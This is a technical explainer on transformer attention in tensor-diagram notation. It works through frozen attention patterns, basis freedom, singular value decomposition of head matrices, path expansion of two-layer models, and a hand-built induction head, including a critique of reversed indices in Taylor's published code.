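The rows are the tokens. The first two copies of x go through the query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$, which shorten each token's vector. Here p is the position that receives information, s is the source position, and a is the wire of size 64:

$$q_{pa} = \sum_r (W_Q)_{ar}\, x_{pr}, \qquad k_{sa} = \sum_r (W_K)_{ar}\, x_{sr}$$

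In the example, this wire has size 1, with $W_Q = (0.5,\ 1)$ and $W_K = (0,\ 1.1)$, so the three queries are 0.5, 1 and 1, and the three keys are 0, 1.1 and 0.

The score for a pair of positions is the dot product of the query at p and the key at s, divided by the square root of the head size, which is 8 in GPT-2 and 1 in the example:

$$S_{ps} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{64}} \sum_a q_{pa}\, k_{sa}$$

The first row of scores is (0, 0.55, 0), and the second and third rows are both (0, 1.1, 0).

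Next comes a bubble with two functions in it. The mask replaces the score by minus infinity wherever s comes after p. Without it, the model could look up the next token during training instead of learning to predict it. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides every row by its sum:

$$A_{ps} = \frac{e^{S_{ps}}}{\sum_{s' \le p} e^{S_{ps'}}}$$

Since $e^{1.1}$ is about 3, the last row turns into 1, 3 and 1 divided by 5, and the whole matrix is

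$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.6 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This is the attention pattern. Its last row means that the third token takes 60 percent of its input from the second token and 20 percent each from the first token and itself. The part of the diagram that produces it is

```
      ┌─ mask, then softmax along s ─────────┐
p ────┼─[x]── r ──[WQ]── a ──[WK]── u ──[x]──┼──── s
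      └──────────────────────────────────────┘
```

where x appears twice, so the pattern isn't linear in x even before the softmax.

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of outer products that add up to it. The attention scores come from a contraction over a wire of size 64, so their rank is at most 64, and in the example it is 1. The attention pattern A always has full rank, because masking makes the entries above the diagonal zero and softmax makes those on the diagonal positive. Its rank is 3 in the example and would be 1,000 for a text of 1,000 tokens, where the scores would still have rank at most 64. Taylor calls attention patterns low-rank matrices, which is true of the scores but not of the patterns.

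The third copy of x goes through the value matrix $W_V$. The head mixes the resulting value vectors in the proportions given by the pattern, and the output matrix $W_O$ brings the mixture back to the size of the residual stream:

$$v_{sc} = \sum_r (W_V)_{cr}\, x_{sr}, \qquad m_{pc} = \sum_s A_{ps}\, v_{sc}, \qquad h_{pt} = \sum_c (W_O)_{tc}\, m_{pc}$$

Wire c is another wire of size 64. In the example it has size 2, and the two matrices are

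$$W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The value vectors are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0). At the third position, the mixture is 0.2 · (1, 0) + 0.6 · (1, 1) + 0.2 · (2, 0) = (1.2, 0.6), and $W_O$ turns it into (1.8, 1.8). The model adds this vector to the third token's residual stream.

Textbooks often describe the last step differently, as placing the twelve mixtures end to end in one vector of 12 · 64 = 768 entries and multiplying it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that the result is the same if we cut the matrix into twelve blocks, multiply each head's mixture by its own block, and add the products, so we can study each head alone.

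### Freezing the pattern

Once the pattern for a text is known, a researcher can store it and treat it as a fixed table of numbers. This is called freezing the attention. The bubble disappears from the diagram, together with the two copies of x inside it:

```
p ───────[A]─────── s ───┐
                        [x]
t ──[WO]── c ──[WV]── r ─┘
```

Only one x is left, with no function around it, so the head is now linear in x. A touches only the position wires, while $W_O$ and $W_V$ touch only the residual wire. It therefore makes no difference which side one contracts first. In the example, mixing the residual vectors themselves gives 0.2 · (1, 0) + 0.6 · (0, 1) + 0.2 · (2, 0) = (0.6, 0.6) at the third position. The joined matrix

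$$W_O W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns that into (1.8, 1.8), as before.

Taylor notes that with the attention frozen, A is the only tensor left in GPT-2 that acts on the position wire. Information moves from one token to another only through an attention pattern.

Elhage and colleagues had reached the same result in algebra. They write the three steps as three factors, from right to left, and then merge them:

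$$h(x) = (\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_O)\,(A \otimes \mathrm{Id})\,(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_V)\, x = (A \otimes W_O W_V)\, x$$

Id is the identity matrix, and ⊗ is the tensor product. The forum post *understanding the tensor product formulation in transformer* explains the product as two maps that each act only on their own space. The first factor to act, $\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_V$, leaves the positions alone and applies $W_V$ to the residual wire. Merging the factors algebraically requires the rule $(A \otimes B)(C \otimes D) = AC \otimes BD$. The rule is unnecessary in the diagram, because an identity matrix is drawn as a bare wire and the three factors already lie on two separate lines.

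For a text of 1,024 tokens, the position and residual wires group into one wire of size 786,432, so $A \otimes W_O W_V$ written out as one matrix would have about 618 billion entries. The drawing keeps $A$ and $W_O W_V$ as separate matrices, with about 1 million and 0.6 million entries. Even the joined matrix $W_O W_V$ is only for reading the model. Elhage and colleagues warn that running a model with joined matrices would be very inefficient, and in GPT-2 $W_O W_V$ has six times as many entries as $W_O$ and $W_V$ together.

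The frozen head matches the real head exactly on the text its attention pattern came from. The frozen head is linear in x, but the real head is not. If x doubles, the frozen head's output at the third position also doubles, to (3.6, 3.6). The real head recomputes its pattern from scores that are now four times as large, which puts about 98 percent of the third row's weight on the second token and gives an output of about (2.10, 3.98).

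### Arbitrary numbers on the wire of size 64

Any joined wire can have an identity matrix inserted without changing the result, and an identity matrix can be split into an invertible matrix R and its inverse. Doing this on wire c and letting $W_V$ absorb one part and $W_O$ the other gives new weights:

$$W_V' = R\, W_V, \qquad W_O' = W_O\, R^{-1}, \qquad W_O' W_V' = W_O W_V$$

Physicists call this gauge freedom. The weights change, but the head computes the same output for every text.

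In the example, let R be the inverse of $W_V$, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). The new value matrix is the identity, and the new output matrix is the joined matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The second token's value vector changes from (1, 1) to (0, 1). The two networks give the same outputs, but anyone reading the first coordinate of the value vectors as a detector for some property would find that property in all three tokens of the old network and only in the first and third tokens of the new one.

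R has 64 rows and 64 columns in GPT-2, so 4,096 numbers between $W_V$ and $W_O$ are arbitrary. The same change is possible on the wire between $W_Q$ and $W_K$, because the scores depend only on the product $W_Q^{\mathsf T} W_K$, so another 4,096 numbers are arbitrary there. GPT-2's attention matrices also have biases, and *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that the biases have to change along with the weights.

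Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, proved that nothing else is arbitrary close to a typical set of weights. If every matrix has full rank and no two heads have the same product $W_Q^{\mathsf T} W_K$, then the only small changes that leave an attention layer's function the same are one invertible matrix on each of the two wires of each head. They proved this for a layer with no mask and no biases. Larger changes can also preserve the function, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists one of them, exchanging two whole heads. The parameter count is consistent with the result. $W_V$ and $W_O$ together have 98,304 entries, and subtracting the 4,096 entries of the invertible matrix on the wire between them leaves 94,208, the number needed to specify a 768 by 768 matrix of rank 64.

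The same proposition suggests that part of what a researcher sees in the trained value coordinates is left over from initialisation. Nguyen and Montúfar show that under gradient flow, an idealised training process with infinitely small steps, the 64 by 64 matrix $W_V W_V^{\mathsf T} - W_O^{\mathsf T} W_O$ keeps the value it had in the initial random weights, whatever the training data. Real training takes finite steps, and in their experiment with a language model some of these quantities drifted over a long run, so this holds only to the extent that the matrix is conserved in practice.

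So the products $W_O W_V$ and $W_Q^{\mathsf T} W_K$ are properties of the model, but individual coordinates of the query, key and value vectors are not. Elhage and colleagues say that these vectors have no privileged basis, and *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that one can identify only the product of the value and output matrices from the output of attention. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) treats the two products as the canonical description of a head. McCormick (2025) drops queries and keys from his explanation of attention and merges their matrices into a single "pattern projection".

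Two other places in the model do have meaningful coordinates. The mask and the softmax act on the position wires of A and treat each position separately, so the entry 0.6 in the example means the same under every choice of R. GELU acts on the wire of size 3,072 inside the MLP block, so R and its inverse would end up on opposite sides of the function and would not cancel.

The joined matrix $W_O W_V$ still has two residual wires, so its entries depend on the basis of the residual stream. Without layer normalisation, one could rotate the whole stream without changing the network's output, provided every matrix connected to it changed to match. In GPT-2 such a rotation would generally change the output, because layer normalisation treats the 768 coordinates separately. A researcher can avoid the dependence on basis by extending the product to $W_U W_O W_V W_E$, whose outer wires index tokens.

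Many newer models have less freedom between queries and keys because they use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. An inserted matrix must commute with these rotations. *GaugeQuant* (2026) finds that for a head of size 64, this leaves only rotations within 32 separate planes. These have 32 angles in total, compared with 2,016 for an unrestricted rotation. Rotary encoding doesn't affect the freedom between values and outputs.

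### Choosing a basis with the singular value decomposition

If the basis on a wire is arbitrary, a researcher can choose one that makes the matrices easier to read. The usual choice comes from the singular value decomposition, which rewrites any matrix as three simpler pieces:

```
t ──[WO]── c ──[WV]── r   =   t ──[U]── i ──●── i ──[V]── r

│

[λ]
```

The dot labeled λ is a diagonal matrix, as in the notation for gates. Its entries, the singular values, are zero or positive and are usually ordered from largest to smallest. U and V each have columns of length 1 that are at right angles to each other. Taylor draws matrices of this kind as triangles, with the tip towards the smaller wire.

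Fixing a value on wire i selects one column of U, one singular value and one column of V, whose product is a matrix of rank 1. The whole matrix is the sum of these. In the example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = 3 \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} + 1 \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first term takes the part of the input along the direction (1, 1) and triples it. The second passes the part along (1, −1) through unchanged. At the second position, the frozen pattern mixes the residual vectors into (0.25, 0.75). The two terms contribute (1.5, 1.5) and (−0.25, 0.25), which add up to the head's output, (1.25, 1.75).

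For GPT-2, *Talking Heads* (2024) uses the singular value decomposition to split both joined matrices of a head into 64 rank-one components, the most a matrix can have when it passes through a wire of size 64. The choice of basis is almost unique. The matrix stays the same if a column of U and the matching column of V both change sign, or if the columns for two equal singular values are rotated by the same angle in U and V.

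Even if the singular vectors form a unique basis, the model might not use those directions. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) tested this in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, using a small model they could inspect completely. It had one attention head and 20 features in a 10-dimensional space, where each feature is a direction that stands for some property of a token. They trained the head to give a high score when one particular feature was present at the receiving position and another at the source. After training, $W_Q^{\mathsf T} W_K$ had a single large singular value, and its two singular vectors pointed along those two features. They also proved that this happens exactly when the features spread evenly in all directions. If the features are correlated, the singular vectors are a distorted version of them.

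In a real model nobody knows the features in advance, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence. If singular vectors match features, then only a few of the terms in

$$x_p^{\mathsf T}\, W_Q^{\mathsf T} W_K\, x_s = \sum_i (x_p \cdot u_i)\, \lambda_i\, (v_i \cdot x_s)$$

should be large for any pair of tokens. Softmax ignores a constant added to a whole row of scores, so they decomposed the difference between the score on one token and the average score on the others. Their test sentences had to be completed with the right one of two names. In Pythia-160M, an open model with published checkpoints from its training, the heads involved typically needed between one and four singular vectors to account for this difference, and the number fell as training went on. Most of the GPT-2 heads they examined also needed few. When they rotated the singular vectors at random and kept the singular values,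 the effect vanished.

That is good evidence that the directions matter to the score, but it comes from heads that earlier work had already picked out for one task, and Franco and colleagues did not directly examine features in real models. They also found that in Pythia the largest contributions to the score often came from among the smallest singular values, which are commonly dropped because this gives the best approximation of a matrix for a given rank. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) describes a head as a channel that opens when two tokens line up with singular vectors whose singular values are large enough. A cutoff on the singular values alone could discard directions that contribute heavily to the score, because a direction's contribution also depends on how strongly it occurs in the residual stream.

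### What the drawing leaves out

GPT-2 applies layer normalisation to the residual stream before each block, a step Taylor leaves out of the analysis of heads. The normalisation subtracts the average of the 768 entries in each token's vector, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies every entry by a learned number and adds a learned bias. Molina (2023) describes the effect as confining the vectors to a sphere. GPT-2 computes the queries, keys and values from the normalised vectors. Doubling x changed the output of the example head, but it would change nothing in a GPT-2 head because the division removes the factor of two.

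Elhage and colleagues show that a fixed matrix and a bias can absorb every step of layer norm except the division, because the other steps are the same for every input. The division multiplies each token's vector by a single number. In the frozen diagram, those numbers form a vector attached by a dot to the position wire s, between A and x. Freezing these numbers too gives a diagram without a bubble, with one correction on the position wire and another on the residual wire. But the frozen numbers, like the attention pattern, vary from text to text.

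Freezing the attention pattern also removes the source of its weights from the diagram. In the example, the weight 0.6 came from the second coordinate of the second token's vector, the only coordinate $W_K$ responds to. In every layer after the first, that vector also includes the outputs of earlier heads. Suppose a researcher sets the second token's vector to zero to see how much the third position depends on it. The frozen head outputs (1.2, 0.6), but the real head recomputes its pattern, gives each of the three tokens a weight of one third, and outputs (2, 1).

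## A two-layer transformer as a sum of paths

A head in the first layer receives only the embeddings, while a head in the second layer receives the embeddings plus whatever the first layer added to them. Elhage and colleagues and Taylor both use path expansion to study this sum in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLP blocks. They keep the parts of the sum separate and follow each one to the output, which can then be written as a sum of terms, one for each route through the layers. The same structure appears in earlier work by Dong and colleagues on the expressive power of transformers, which Elhage and colleagues credit.

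### Ten terms from two heads

Let the example head from GPT-2's architecture be the only head in layer 1, and leave out layer normalisation. Write x for the embeddings and h for what this head adds. After layer 1, the residual stream is:

| Position | x | h | x + h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (1.25, 1.75) | (1.25, 2.75) |
| 3 | (2, 0) | (1.8, 1.8) | (3.8, 1.8) |

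Layer 2 also has one head, which reads x + h at its query, key and value inputs. Taylor draws this head once for each combination of x or h at the three inputs, which gives 2 · 2 · 2 = 8 drawings. The residual stream also carries x and h past layer 2 directly to the output, which adds two terms for a total of ten.

Three of the ten paths involve no composition, meaning that neither head takes the other's output as input. They are x, h, and the second head with x at every input. Three more have h at exactly one input of the second head. Elhage and colleagues call these query, key and value composition, or Q-, K- and V-composition. The last four have h at two or three inputs.

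### Query and key composition

Query and key composition change the second head's scores. Write QK2 for the second head's product $W_Q^{\mathsf T} W_K$, OV1 for the first head's product $W_O W_V$, and A1 for the first head's attention pattern. Each of the four parts of the scores is then a straight chain of matrices, with the receiving position p at one end and the source position s at the other:

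```
neither   p ──[x]──[QK2]──[x]── s
query     p ──[A1]──[x]──[OV1]──[QK2]──[x]── s
key       p ──[x]──[QK2]──[OV1]──[x]──[A1]── s
both      p ──[A1]──[x]──[OV1]──[QK2]──[OV1]──[x]──[A1]── s
```

In the second chain, the query depends on information that the first head has moved to position p. In the third, the key depends on information that the first head has moved to position s. The drawing for key composition is the mirror image of the one for query composition, except that QK2 keeps its orientation.

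Elhage and colleagues write these parts algebraically as tensors with six indices. A score depends on two copies of x, and removing both from the drawing leaves the same six indices as open wires, two where each copy was and one at each end.

Suppose the second head has $W_Q = (1, -2)$ and $W_K = (-1, 1)$. At the third position, x contributes 2 to the query and h contributes −1.8. The keys are (−1, 1, −2) from x and (−1, 0.5, 0) from h. The third row of scores is therefore:

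| Part | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2 | 2 | −4 |
| Query composition | 1.8 | −1.8 | 3.6 |
| Key composition | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1.8 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Sum | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.4 |

The sum equals the score computed directly from x + h, so splitting the scores is exact. The second head then applies softmax to the sum, which gives an attention pattern whose third row is (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) to two decimal places.

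### Value composition

Value composition leaves the second head's pattern alone and changes what the head moves. With both patterns frozen, the drawing has two lines that meet only at x:

```
p ──[A2]── s ──[A1]── u ──┐
                         [x]
t ──[OV2]──[OV1]── r ─────┘
```

The position line and the residual line contract separately, as they do in a single frozen head, so the two heads become one frozen head with the pattern A2 A1 and the weight matrix OV2 OV1. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. Query and key composition don't reduce to a single head in this way.

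In the example, multiplying the third row of A2 by A1 gives

$$(0.25,\ 0.5,\ 0.25)\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.6 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix} = (0.425,\ 0.525,\ 0.05).$$

The entries are positive and add up to 1, so they form a row of an attention pattern. The third token receives 42.5 percent of its input from the first token, partly through the second token, which received information from the first in the previous layer. Let OV2 have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Then OV2 OV1 has rows (3, 3) and (1, 2), and the virtual head adds (3.15, 1.575) at the third position.

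This makes virtual heads useful. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token combine into one that attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often see heads that attend to the previous token but not heads that attend two tokens back, and suggest that virtual heads may already provide the second function. They also imagine a head that finds the subject of a sentence combining with one that finds the previous clause.

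With both patterns frozen, the whole network follows from multiplying out two brackets:

$$(\mathrm{Id} + A_2 \otimes OV_2)(\mathrm{Id} + A_1 \otimes OV_1)\,x$$

$$= x + (A_1 \otimes OV_1)\,x + (A_2 \otimes OV_2)\,x + (A_2 A_1 \otimes OV_2\, OV_1)\,x$$

At the third position, these four paths contribute (2, 0), (1.8, 1.8), (1.25, 0.5) and (3.15, 1.575). They add up to (8.2, 3.875), the same result as running the two layers in order. The first is the direct path, which moves no information between positions, so it can only capture which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack".

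### How fast the terms multiply

Suppose the residual stream is a sum of T terms, and the next layer has H heads. Each head can take any of the T terms at each of its three inputs, which gives T³ terms per head. The T old terms remain in the stream, so the new total is

$$T + H\,T^3 .$$

Frozen attention leaves only the value input free. Each head then adds T terms, and the total after L layers is $(1+H)^L$.

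| Layers | One head, all terms | One head, frozen | Twelve heads, all terms | Twelve heads, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 26,377 | 169 |
| 3 | 1,010 | 8 | about 220 trillion | 2,197 |
| 4 | about 1 billion | 16 | about 10⁴⁴ | 28,561 |

Taylor writes that the number of terms grows exponentially with the number of layers. That is right for frozen attention, where every layer multiplies the count by the same factor. The full expansion, which gives his ten terms, grows faster because each layer roughly cubes the count, tripling its number of digits. For GPT-2's attention heads, twelve in each of twelve layers, the frozen count is about 23 trillion and the full count has about 293,000 digits.

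Most of the 26,377 terms for two layers come from multiplying scores by values. Each second-layer head has 13 · 13 = 169 score parts and 13 value parts, which multiply to 2,197 terms. Elhage and colleagues avoid this multiplication by expanding the scores and the output separately. This gives 169 score parts for each of the twelve second-layer heads, or 2,028 in total, plus 169 paths to the output: the direct path, 24 paths through single heads and 144 through pairs of heads.

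The number of paths with a given number of heads grows more slowly with depth than the total number of paths. Elhage and colleagues note that the number of heads grows linearly, the number of pairs quadratically and the number of triples cubically. GPT-2 has 144 heads and 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, so if the long paths hardly mattered, a researcher could list the rest. Interpreting them would be harder, because a single path from input token to output score is a matrix with 50,257 rows and columns, or about 2.5 billion entries.

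### What softmax and layer normalisation break

The expansion is exact for the attention scores before softmax, and for the output once the attention patterns are held fixed. The ten-term sum is not exact, because it carries the split through softmax, which is nonlinear. Taylor says this in a note that is missing from the forum version, *graphical tensor notation for interpretability*.

Softmax exponentiates the sum of the four score parts, which gives a product of exponentials, so the parts' effects multiply. Applying softmax to each part separately would give four rows that together sum to 4, but the real row sums to 1.

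In the example, key composition adds 1 to the second token's score and subtracts 2 from the first token's. How much this changes the attention depends on the other parts of the score. When the other three parts are present, adding key composition raises the second token's share of the attention from 8 to 50 percent. When only the first part is present, adding it raises that share from 98.0 to 99.8 percent.

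Taylor's note calls the nonlinearities "pretty linear", which is a fair approximation when the scores in a row are close together. With three tokens, softmax then gives each token a weight of roughly one third, plus one third of how far its score is above the row's average. For the second token in the example, this gives 0.49, against a true weight of 0.50. Because the approximation is linear, it also splits among the four parts, which add 1.11, −1.00, 0.44 and −0.40 to the initial third. The total is nearly right, but the first part alone is larger than 1, the total attention in the row. When the scores are further apart, as in a head that gives one token nearly all its attention, the total is also inaccurate.

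Layer normalisation causes a different problem, because it divides each token's vector by a number. Elhage and colleagues treat this number as a variable weight on every path that passes through that layer norm. If the divisors are held fixed, the paths still add up exactly. But the divisor depends on the whole vector, so removing one path would change the divisor for the others. Paths through different layers also have different divisors, which makes their sizes hard to compare.

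MLP blocks have only one input, so they add just one kind of composition. Taylor notes that including them would require replacing their stronger nonlinearity with a linear approximation.

### Measuring the paths in a small model

Taylor gives a reason to hope that the short paths contribute most of the output. Each head writes to only 64 of the 768 dimensions of the residual stream, so heads in different layers need not interact. A footnote weakens this argument, because twelve heads of size 64 can together fill all 768 dimensions. If every head contributes substantially, some heads in the next layer have to interact with them.

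Elhage and colleagues tested the question in 2021 on a two-layer attention-only model, with a method that never has to compute the paths one by one. They first run the model and save its attention patterns. All later runs use these saved patterns. In run 2, each head computes its output, but the program saves the output and adds zeros to the stream instead. In run 3, the program adds the outputs saved in run 2 and saves the new ones, and run 4 repeats this with the outputs from run 3. For the third token in the example, the final vectors are:

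| Run | What the heads add | Final vector | Paths included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nothing | (2, 0) | Direct path |
| 3 | Outputs saved in run 2 | (5.05, 2.3) | Direct path and single heads |
| 4 | Outputs saved in run 3 | (8.2, 3.875) | All, including pairs |

The difference in prediction loss between runs 3 and 4 measures the contribution of all 144 pairs together. Elhage and colleagues found it "pretty small" and concluded that anyone interpreting such a model should focus on the direct path and the single heads, especially those in the second layer. They expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models, which have many more of them.

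This result covers only value composition, because freezing the attention patterns preserves every effect of query and key composition. In the same model, key composition was essential to the heads that continue repeated sequences.

To find which heads compose, they multiplied the first head's matrix by the second head's and took the Frobenius norm of the product, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They divided this by the norms of the two matrices and subtracted the value expected for random matrices. The original figure showed only key composition, all of it with a single first-layer head. They later found a bug in their code, which had moved a matrix from one end of a product to the other to save time. This preserves the trace but can change the Frobenius norm. For the matrices A and B in the trace loop example, AB and BA both have trace 21, but their Frobenius norms are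 about 25.4 and 21.7. In a diagram, the squared norm is a loop containing the product and its mirror image, and this move gives the matrix different neighbours on that loop. The corrected figure showed more composition, with two of the second-layer heads also relying on another first-layer head.

### Whether a few paths are enough

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) multiplied out every path of a trained one-layer transformer with an MLP block. The model has four heads, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and no layer normalisation, so each path is a fixed product of matrices. The paper replaces the MLP block with a trained substitute, made of 4,096 units called features that are easier to interpret, and an error term for what the substitute misses. The expansion turned the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights, each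 linking one token, position, feature or output to another. About 105 million of these are attention scores, with one entry per head for each pair of inputs.

One prediction shows how the paths combine. The model has to finish the word ACETYLCHOLINE after the token "IN". The direct path gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the MLP path to "ATION". None of them ranks the correct token, "E", first, but the model predicts it because it is the only token that all three score fairly highly. The largest weight from "IN" along the direct path favours "utions". Selecting the largest terms would have kept this weight, even though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data.

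Turner and colleagues therefore ranked the weights by how much removing each one would change the model's output probabilities. Removing the lowest-ranked 70 percent raised the loss by about 0.01 nats (the unit for loss computed with natural logarithms), and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. Both increases are small compared with the training loss of about 3.33 nats. Keeping only 1 percent, about as many weights as the original model had parameters, damaged the model badly.

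In a random sample, 47.6 percent of the weights lowered the loss on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that about 2.4 percent of all weights provide 90 percent of the benefit. That is still about eight million weights for one layer. They attribute this large number more to the choice of units than to the model, and think that a different basis might need far fewer.

It is less clear how this applies to large models. Turner and colleagues say their measurements don't scale well to the largest models. In earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, the same group found many weights between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Those weights can't contribute to the output on such text, so the expansion of a large model is sparser than its raw size suggests, though this doesn't establish how many of the remaining weights matter.

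A single task or text may need far fewer terms than the whole model. For example, Franco and colleagues found small numbers of singular vectors when they looked at one pair of tokens at a time in heads already linked to one task. Turner and colleagues also describe work by Gao and colleagues, who trained transformers with most of their weights forced to zero and then isolated a small circuit for each task. These models were easier to interpret but less capable, although the trade-off improved with size. When Drori repeated the approach, some of the small circuits did not match what the model was computing.

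## An induction head built by hand

A language model that has read "the quick brown fox the quick brown" should predict "fox" next. It can do this without knowing anything about foxes, by finding the earlier "brown" and predicting the token that followed it. Elhage and colleagues called the attention heads that do this "induction heads" and found them only in models with at least two attention layers.

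An induction head needs an earlier layer because a first-layer head can only compare the embeddings of two tokens. The induction head has to fetch information from "fox", but the embedding of "fox" doesn't show that "brown" came before it. An earlier head has to add that information at the position of "fox". Taylor builds a small circuit of this kind by hand from the key-composition term of the path expansion.

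### A previous-token head and a matching head

The first head copies each token to the position after it. Its attention pattern is the same for every text:

$$P_{qk} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k = q-1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here q is the position that receives information and k is the position it comes from. Researchers call this a previous-token head.

The second head compares the current token with those copies. Its score for a destination d and a source s is the chain for key composition:

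```
d ──[x]──[QK2]──[OV1]──[x]── u ──[P]── s
```

P is nonzero only where u is the position just before s, so the score is

$$S_{ds} = x_d^{\mathsf T}\; QK_2\; OV_1\; x_{s-1} .$$

Taylor requires the product of QK2 and OV1 to act as an identity matrix on the relevant directions. The score is then large when token d matches the token before s and close to zero otherwise.

Neither matrix has to be an identity by itself. Suppose the vocabulary is just the four words of the phrase, and each residual vector has eight entries. The first four mark the token's own word with a 1, and the last four are free for the word before it. These weights then do the job, with I the 4 by 4 identity matrix:

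$$OV_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ I & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad QK_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & I \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad QK_2\, OV_1 = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

OV1 moves a word from the first half to the second half of the vector. QK2 compares the first half of the query's vector with the second half of the key's vector. Keeping the halves separate also makes the other three parts of the second head's score zero.

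For the last "brown", the scores are:

| Source | Token | Token before it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the | none | 0 |
| 1 | quick | the | 0 |
| 2 | brown | quick | 0 |
| 3 | fox | brown | 1 |
| 4 | the | fox | 0 |
| 5 | quick | the | 0 |
| 6 | brown | quick | 0 |

"Fox" scores 1 and the other six tokens score 0, so softmax would give "fox" only 31 percent of the attention. Multiplying QK2 by 5 raises that to 96 percent.

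The second head then has to copy "fox" into the vector at the last position. If its OV matrix copies the word half unchanged, the model still predicts "brown", because the last position already holds "brown" with weight 1 from its own embedding and "fox" arrives with weight 0.96. Taylor mentions this in a footnote and expects the circuit will probably have to subtract the original "brown". Doubling the OV matrix also works here, giving "fox" 1.92 and "brown" 1.03.

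### The circuit as wires

Since the product of QK2 and OV1 is an identity on the word half, it becomes a bare wire in the drawing. The second head's OV matrix does too, apart from its scale:

```
    ┌─ mask, then softmax along s ────┐
d ──┼─[x]───────[x]── u ──[P]─────────┼── s ──[x]── word
    └─────────────────────────────────┘
```

The three copies of x all represent the text. All the weights have become wires, and P is a two-wire copy tensor with its ones shifted one place off the diagonal. Taylor calls this circuit a virtual induction head, but Elhage and colleagues use "virtual head" for value composition.

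A real first-layer head can only approximate P. Softmax never produces an exact zero, and it makes every row add up to 1, but the first row of P is all zeros. The first token of a text has nothing before it, so in a real head it attends to itself. In the example, this would record "the" as its own predecessor, and the second "the" would then divide its attention between the first "the" and "quick". Taylor's construction also leaves out the positional information a real head needs to find the previous token.

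### Two reversals in the printed version

Taylor's paper gives the previous-token pattern as $A_{k,q} = \delta_{k,q+1}$, where δ is the copy tensor. The formula equals 1 when the key is one place after the query, so it describes a head that attends to the next token. The surrounding text describes a head that attends to the previous token, so the formula should be $\delta_{k,q-1}$.

Taylor also tests the circuit numerically and plots its attention pattern. The code, which also appears in *graphical tensor notation for interpretability*, computes the scores by contracting x, a match matrix, x again and the previous-token matrix:

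```
'seq0 hidden0, hidden0 hidden1, seq1 hidden1, seq1 seq2 -> seq2 seq0'
```

The code then applies softmax along the last index, so `seq2` is the destination and `seq0` the source. The previous-token matrix has its ones at row i and column i − 1, so summing over `seq1` keeps only the token at `seq2` + 1. The score for destination d and source s is therefore $x_s \cdot x_{d+1}$, when it should be $x_d \cdot x_{s-1}$. This means the published code uses the token after the destination, which is the token the model is supposed to predict. The mask doesn't prevent this, because it blocks d and every later source, but the future token is already part of the scores for the earlier sources.

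The last "brown" in the seven-token phrase has no token after it, so every score there is 0 and the attention spreads evenly over the earlier tokens. The published code therefore fails at the one position where the prediction matters. If "red" replaces the last "brown", a causal circuit, which uses only tokens already seen, still attends from the second "quick" to "brown". The published code no longer finds a match at that "quick", because "red" has not occurred before.

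The einsum contains two reversals. It attaches the previous-token matrix the wrong way round, and it reads the chain from the wrong end. Each could happen without the other:

| Previous-token matrix | Chain read | Score for d and s | Last "brown" attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correctly | $x_d \cdot x_{s-1}$ | fox |
| Reversed | Correctly | $x_d \cdot x_{s+1}$ | both tokens "quick" |
| Correct | Backwards | $x_{d-1} \cdot x_s$ | both tokens "quick" |
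| Reversed | Backwards | $x_{d+1} \cdot x_s$ | no token in particular |

The error doesn't show in Taylor's test because the test sequence repeats six random vectors three times. In the correct circuit, s − 1 has to be a multiple of six places before d. In the published code, s has to be a multiple of six places before d + 1, which is the same condition. One reversal alone would have put the attention two places too early in the plot, but with both the plot looks like that of an induction head.

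Counting the eighteen positions from 0, the two versions still differ at destinations 5, 11 and 17. Destination 5 has no match in the correct circuit because its token is new, but the published code attends to token 0 because token 6 is a copy of token 0. At destination 11, the correct circuit attends only to token 6, while the published code splits its attention between tokens 0 and 6. At destination 17, the correct circuit attends to tokens 6 and 12, while the published code spreads its attention over all seventeen earlier tokens. Destinations before 5 have no matches in either version, and the remaining destinations have the same matches in both.

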